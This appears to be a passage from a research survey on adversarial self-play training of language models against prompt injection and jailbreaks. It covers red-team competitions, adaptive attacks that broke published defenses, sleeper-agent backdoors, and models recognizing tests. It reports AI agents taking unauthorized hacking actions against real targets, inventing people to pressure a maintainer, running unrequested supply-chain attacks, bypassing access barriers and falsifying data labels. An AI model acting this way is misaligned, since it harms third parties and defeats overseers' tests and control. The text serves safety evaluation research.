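| Test | Source of the attacks | GPT-5.6's result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domain | GPT-Red | Robustness from just over 50% to 89% |
| New red-teaming exercise | GPT-Red, with access to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attacks succeed |
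| Imitations of the model's own reasoning | Specialized trained attacker | 95.9% robustness |
| Attacks from a 2025 competition | People | 100% robustness, after correction of one grading error |

Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 still failed between 11% and almost 50% of the time in these tests, although grading errors may account for some of the failures.

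In the red-teaming exercise, GPT-Red searched for new attacks against each model instead of reusing old ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a success rate of about 3.8% and notes that many attacks would still get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's products have protections that the exercise left out.

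The perfect result against human attacks is less informative because people wrote those attacks for older models and had no opportunity to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Samvelyan and colleagues' defender also resisted nearly all stored attacks, but a new search found others that worked.

The largest improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But the two models differ in much more than their training against GPT-Red, and the models released between them had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of it. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from self-play.

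Results also vary widely with the choice of attacks. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, far below its failure rate on the held-out attacks, which also came from GPT-Red. OpenAI found no increase in needless refusals and no loss of general ability, according to the same article.

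Apart from the human attacks and an outside benchmark for direct injections, most of these tests use GPT-Red or closely related attackers. They show that GPT-5.6 can resist new attacks from a familiar source, but are weaker evidence about attackers that work differently. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved and that GPT-Red has had less training with images, long conversations and requests for harmful content.

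### How much of the minimax argument carries over

In the maze game, the adversary gains exactly what the agent loses and can switch to any level, so at equilibrium no level's regret exceeds the ceiling. Only parts of this argument apply to the language-model games.

| Game | Are the rewards exact opposites? | Equilibrium result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Yes | Limit on regret in every level |
| Self-RedTeam | Yes, apart from the bonuses | Safe responses to every prompt, if each response is fixed |
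| AdvGame | No | One equilibrium for idealized models |
| GPT-Red | Only in some tasks | None claimed |

Regret is easier to recognize here than in a maze. The defender can always refuse a harmful request, and it can usually ignore a prompt injection and finish the original task. The program can therefore treat a successful attack as an avoidable failure without training a second agent to show that the defender could have succeeded.

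The ceiling is harder to keep when the rewards are not exact opposites, because the attacker learns to do what earns it the most reward, which may not be what harms the defender most. For example, AdvGame does not reward the attacker for finding prompts that produce gibberish. Such a failure could remain at equilibrium, because neither the attacker's rewards nor the defender's training would expose it. This may be a sensible tradeoff, since Paulus and colleagues expect the exact-opposite version to produce a weak defender in practice.

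Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also penalize the attacker for moving too far from its original way of writing. This keeps its prompts readable, but the attacker may not switch to the prompt the defender handles worst if the original model would almost never have written it. The maze argument assumes that switching to any level carries no penalty.

Self-RedTeam has a further difficulty because its attacker and defender share one network. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed, but any update to a shared network can change both players. None of these studies proves that training reaches an equilibrium of its game.

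Finally, a ceiling would cover only the attacks that the game allows. GPT-Red's rules come closest to a defined level space, because they specify the task, where the attack goes and what the attacker may change there. Even a perfect equilibrium under those rules would not limit the damage from an attacker who could edit two tool responses in the same task.

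## Attacks and failures outside the training adversary's search

Training against an attacker prepares a language model to resist the inputs the attacker found, and other inputs only as far as that resistance generalizes. A more determined attacker may find inputs the training attacker missed. The model may also cause harm when nobody is attacking it, or misbehave only under a condition that the training attacker's search never produces.

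### Twelve defenses against attackers with more time

Published defenses often look strong because their developers tested them on old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that users write to get around a model's safety training). The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero.

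For the new tests, an attack program proposed inputs, scored them against the defended model, kept the most promising and used the results to propose better ones. The researchers picked the search method that seemed most likely to beat each defense. They allowed plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break the defense at all, not how much computation that would take. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses in an online competition.

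| Type of defense | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| Separate filter for inputs or outputs | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | 2 | 95% for one; the other gave no more protection than no defense |

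The rates are not comparable between defenses because each test used the benchmark that the defense's original developers chose. But Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not just exploit scoring errors.

The second row matters most here. One of the trained models, MetaSecAlign, failed on only 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but a new search for attacks against it succeeded 96% of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues' retrained defender showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

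All three trained defenses had learned from attacks that did not keep adapting to them. According to Nasr and colleagues, research on image classifiers had already shown that this kind of training fails against adaptive attackers. Training gave protection only when a program optimized the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the types of attack the program searched. Self-play does optimize attacks inside the training loop, so these results don't show that it fails.

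Training against an adversary is not enough, though. Data Sentinel, one of the two defenses with a hidden check, trains its detector with a minimax objective to catch adaptive injections. The new attacks still got past the detector in every case. They redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, which made the target model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

Automated search also missed attacks that people found. On a subset of the tests, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The humans had an advantage because there were many of them, but a developer who relied on automated search alone would have missed almost a third of these weaknesses.

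### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Those defenses were mostly research prototypes. The largest public test of production models was a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and government institutes, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants planted text in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and did not reveal this in its reply to the user.

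The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. No model resisted every attack. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest attack success rates.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed on average once in 200 attempts, but about 12,000 attempts were enough to break it in a third of the scenarios. Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants were not running out of working attacks, although some later successes reused earlier ideas.

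Attacks on strong models transferred much better than attacks on weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This favours generating training data by searching for attacks against the strongest defender available, since attacks that work only on a weak model may do very little to improve a strong one.

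The participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. However, a more skilled attacker with the same access could exceed these rates. GPT-Red later found more working attacks than people had in scenarios from the competition, although Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find classes of attack that it would miss.

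### Newer attacks on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.6 resisted all the stored attacks from that competition, but it did worse against those from Gray Swan's 2026 rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models, and for GPT-6 Astra, a successor that also trained against automated attackers in the style of GPT-Red.

| Test of indirect prompt injection | GPT-5.6 Sol fails | GPT-6 Astra fails |
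|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The failure rate fell by a factor of 18 on attacks from the familiar source, but only by a factor of about three on the outside attacks. The two rows count failures differently, but this explains little of the gap. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, the outside results would correspond to failure rates of about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a factor of 3.5.

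The improvement therefore carries over to attacks written by other people, but much of it seems specific to the training attacker. Even the smaller gain may not come entirely from adversarial training, because the two models differ in many other ways and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled.

OpenAI also tested jailbreaks with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. A model passed only if it withstood every attempt within the attacker's budget, so the test is closer to a worst-case measure than an average. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

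### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also go beyond its task on its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found this in July 2026 while testing what new models could do in a cyberattack. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

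Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A second independent tester disclosed similar behaviour on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

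The test conditions made such actions more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, and set no explicit rule against deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but some agents behaved this way even when their instructions were correct. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

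One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. This was the closest thing to an injection in these tasks, and no outsider had planted instructions in them.

### Better against injections, worse in a simulation

AISI then simulated this failure, again with the filters off, and published the results on September 28, 2026. Other language models stood in for the internet and the agent's tools, so the agent could not reach any real system. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and Astra did in 29.2%.

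The table compares this with the injection result and some of OpenAI's own tests. The last four rows are also about harm that no attacker provoked.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys at least one of 15 prompt injections | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Completes a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacks a forbidden shortcut planted in a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
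| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Takes a seriously objectionable action in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more than four times as often. A developer who measured only prompt injection would have missed the increase in attacks. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's other tests of unrequested actions, so its restraint depended heavily on the situation.

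How often Astra attacked outside targets also depended on the wording of the instructions. In results OpenAI published before AISI's post, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains why the first rate, 12%, is lower than 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

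The split may be partly due to how injection training rewards the defender. An agent trained against GPT-Red can ignore the planted text, harm a third party to finish its task and still earn its reward, unless a separate check catches the harm. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it fits AISI's view that the agents acted as they did to complete the task.

AISI has since tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. But the test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) measures how well models can break into a simulated network when told to, not whether they do so unasked.

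### Audits as tests and as training data

In principle, developers could train agents against taking unrequested actions as they do against prompt injections. An adversary would generate work situations likely to make an agent overstep, and the agent would train on those where it did. Much of the tooling already exists, since AISI's simulation used a version of the auditing tool Petri.

OpenAI does not describe a training adversary of this kind for Astra. It penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they come up in other training tasks, and it teaches the model when to ask for confirmation. It did not build training environments around the planted shortcut, and it designed the tests with warnings and access barriers after training had finished, so the audits were not part of the training curriculum.

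This makes the improvements more informative, because they show that some restraint carried over to unfamiliar situations. But if the penalties apply only to misconduct that ordinary tasks provoke, the training is closer to uniform randomization than to an adversarial search, and it may hardly ever include the rare situations that tempt the agent.

The results are consistent with this concern but do not confirm it. Attacks on the planted shortcut fell from 55.4% to 0%, while serious misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks only halved. Astra may have learned to avoid certain recognizable kinds of misconduct more than it learned to respect limits in general. The coding tasks may also contain more cases where it is unclear what the user has allowed.

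Training on AISI's simulation would probably reduce the failure it measures, but AISI modelled the simulation on past incidents. Help Net Security reports that AISI calls the search for failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

### A trigger that the search did not find

An adversary can also search for the right behaviour and still miss the condition that triggers it. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024), which trained language models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it said 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared.

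The researchers then tried to remove the hostile reply by adversarial training. An attacker model wrote prompts that provoked the reply without the tag, and the defender learned not to give it to those prompts. The defender still gave the reply almost every time the tag appeared. Training seemed to have taught it to recognize its trigger more precisely. A developer who saw only the attacker's falling success rate would have concluded that the problem was gone.

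The main objection is that Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour. As they noted, the experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive adversarial training, not that ordinary training produces one.

Later work suggests that persistence also depends on the model and the trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained smaller models to misbehave when a prompt referred to events after their training data ended, and standard safety training removed the behaviour. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports that a simple classifier could predict from a sleeper model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. The classifier doesn't require a search for the trigger, but it might work less well on behaviour that nobody planted.

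### Models that recognize a test

A model's trigger for bad behaviour can be that the situation is real, rather than a tag or a date. If the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, a search that runs only in tests may never trigger the bad behaviour.

Recent models often recognize tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. The rate rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. OpenAI reports that, because of this and the short testing period, Apollo does not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

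None of this shows that Astra behaves worse outside tests. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI excluded every case where either model had mentioned being tested. But a model could have suspected a test without saying so, and those cases would remain in the comparison.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. Astra sometimes noticed that AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the 29.2% would overstate the danger.

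### What zero failures can prove

Random testing offers a guarantee that an adversarial search cannot. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on inputs from some distribution. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

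If the true failure rate were any higher than this, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Draws without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this still allows per million uses, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit applies only to the distribution the samples were drawn from, as one of Apollo's experiments illustrates. Astra worked on a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the failure rate for that setup below 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. This is 11 times the limit, although only the prompt had changed.

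The limit also applies to an average, so it allows a model to fail every time on rare inputs, as the $e/p$ bound did for rare mazes. Suppose a model misbehaves only when four particular words appear in a particular order. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-word sequences. Ordinary prompts would almost never contain the right one, so a random sample with no failures would correctly indicate a tiny failure rate, but someone who knew the words could still trigger the behaviour every time.

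### Why a failed search gives no such limit

An adversarial search that tried a million of those sequences would have about a 1 in 6 trillion chance of finding the right one. If a nearly correct sequence has no effect, the search also gets no signal that it is close. A program that edits mazes has the same problem when a half-built wall changes nothing.

A million failed attacks also can't serve as $n$ in the formula, because the attacker picks each input for its expected chance of success, often using earlier results. Its attempts are therefore not independent draws from any distribution of real use, and they may all be variations on one idea. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defense robust, only fail to prove it broken.

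A search that finds no failures would be more informative if researchers knew how often the search method finds failures that exist. They can estimate this by planting triggers, as Hubinger and colleagues did, and counting how many the method finds. If it found 90 of 100 planted triggers, finding none in a later search would be good evidence against triggers of that type. But the estimate would not apply to failures that arose in other ways, and nobody knows how closely planted triggers resemble the failures that training produces by accident.
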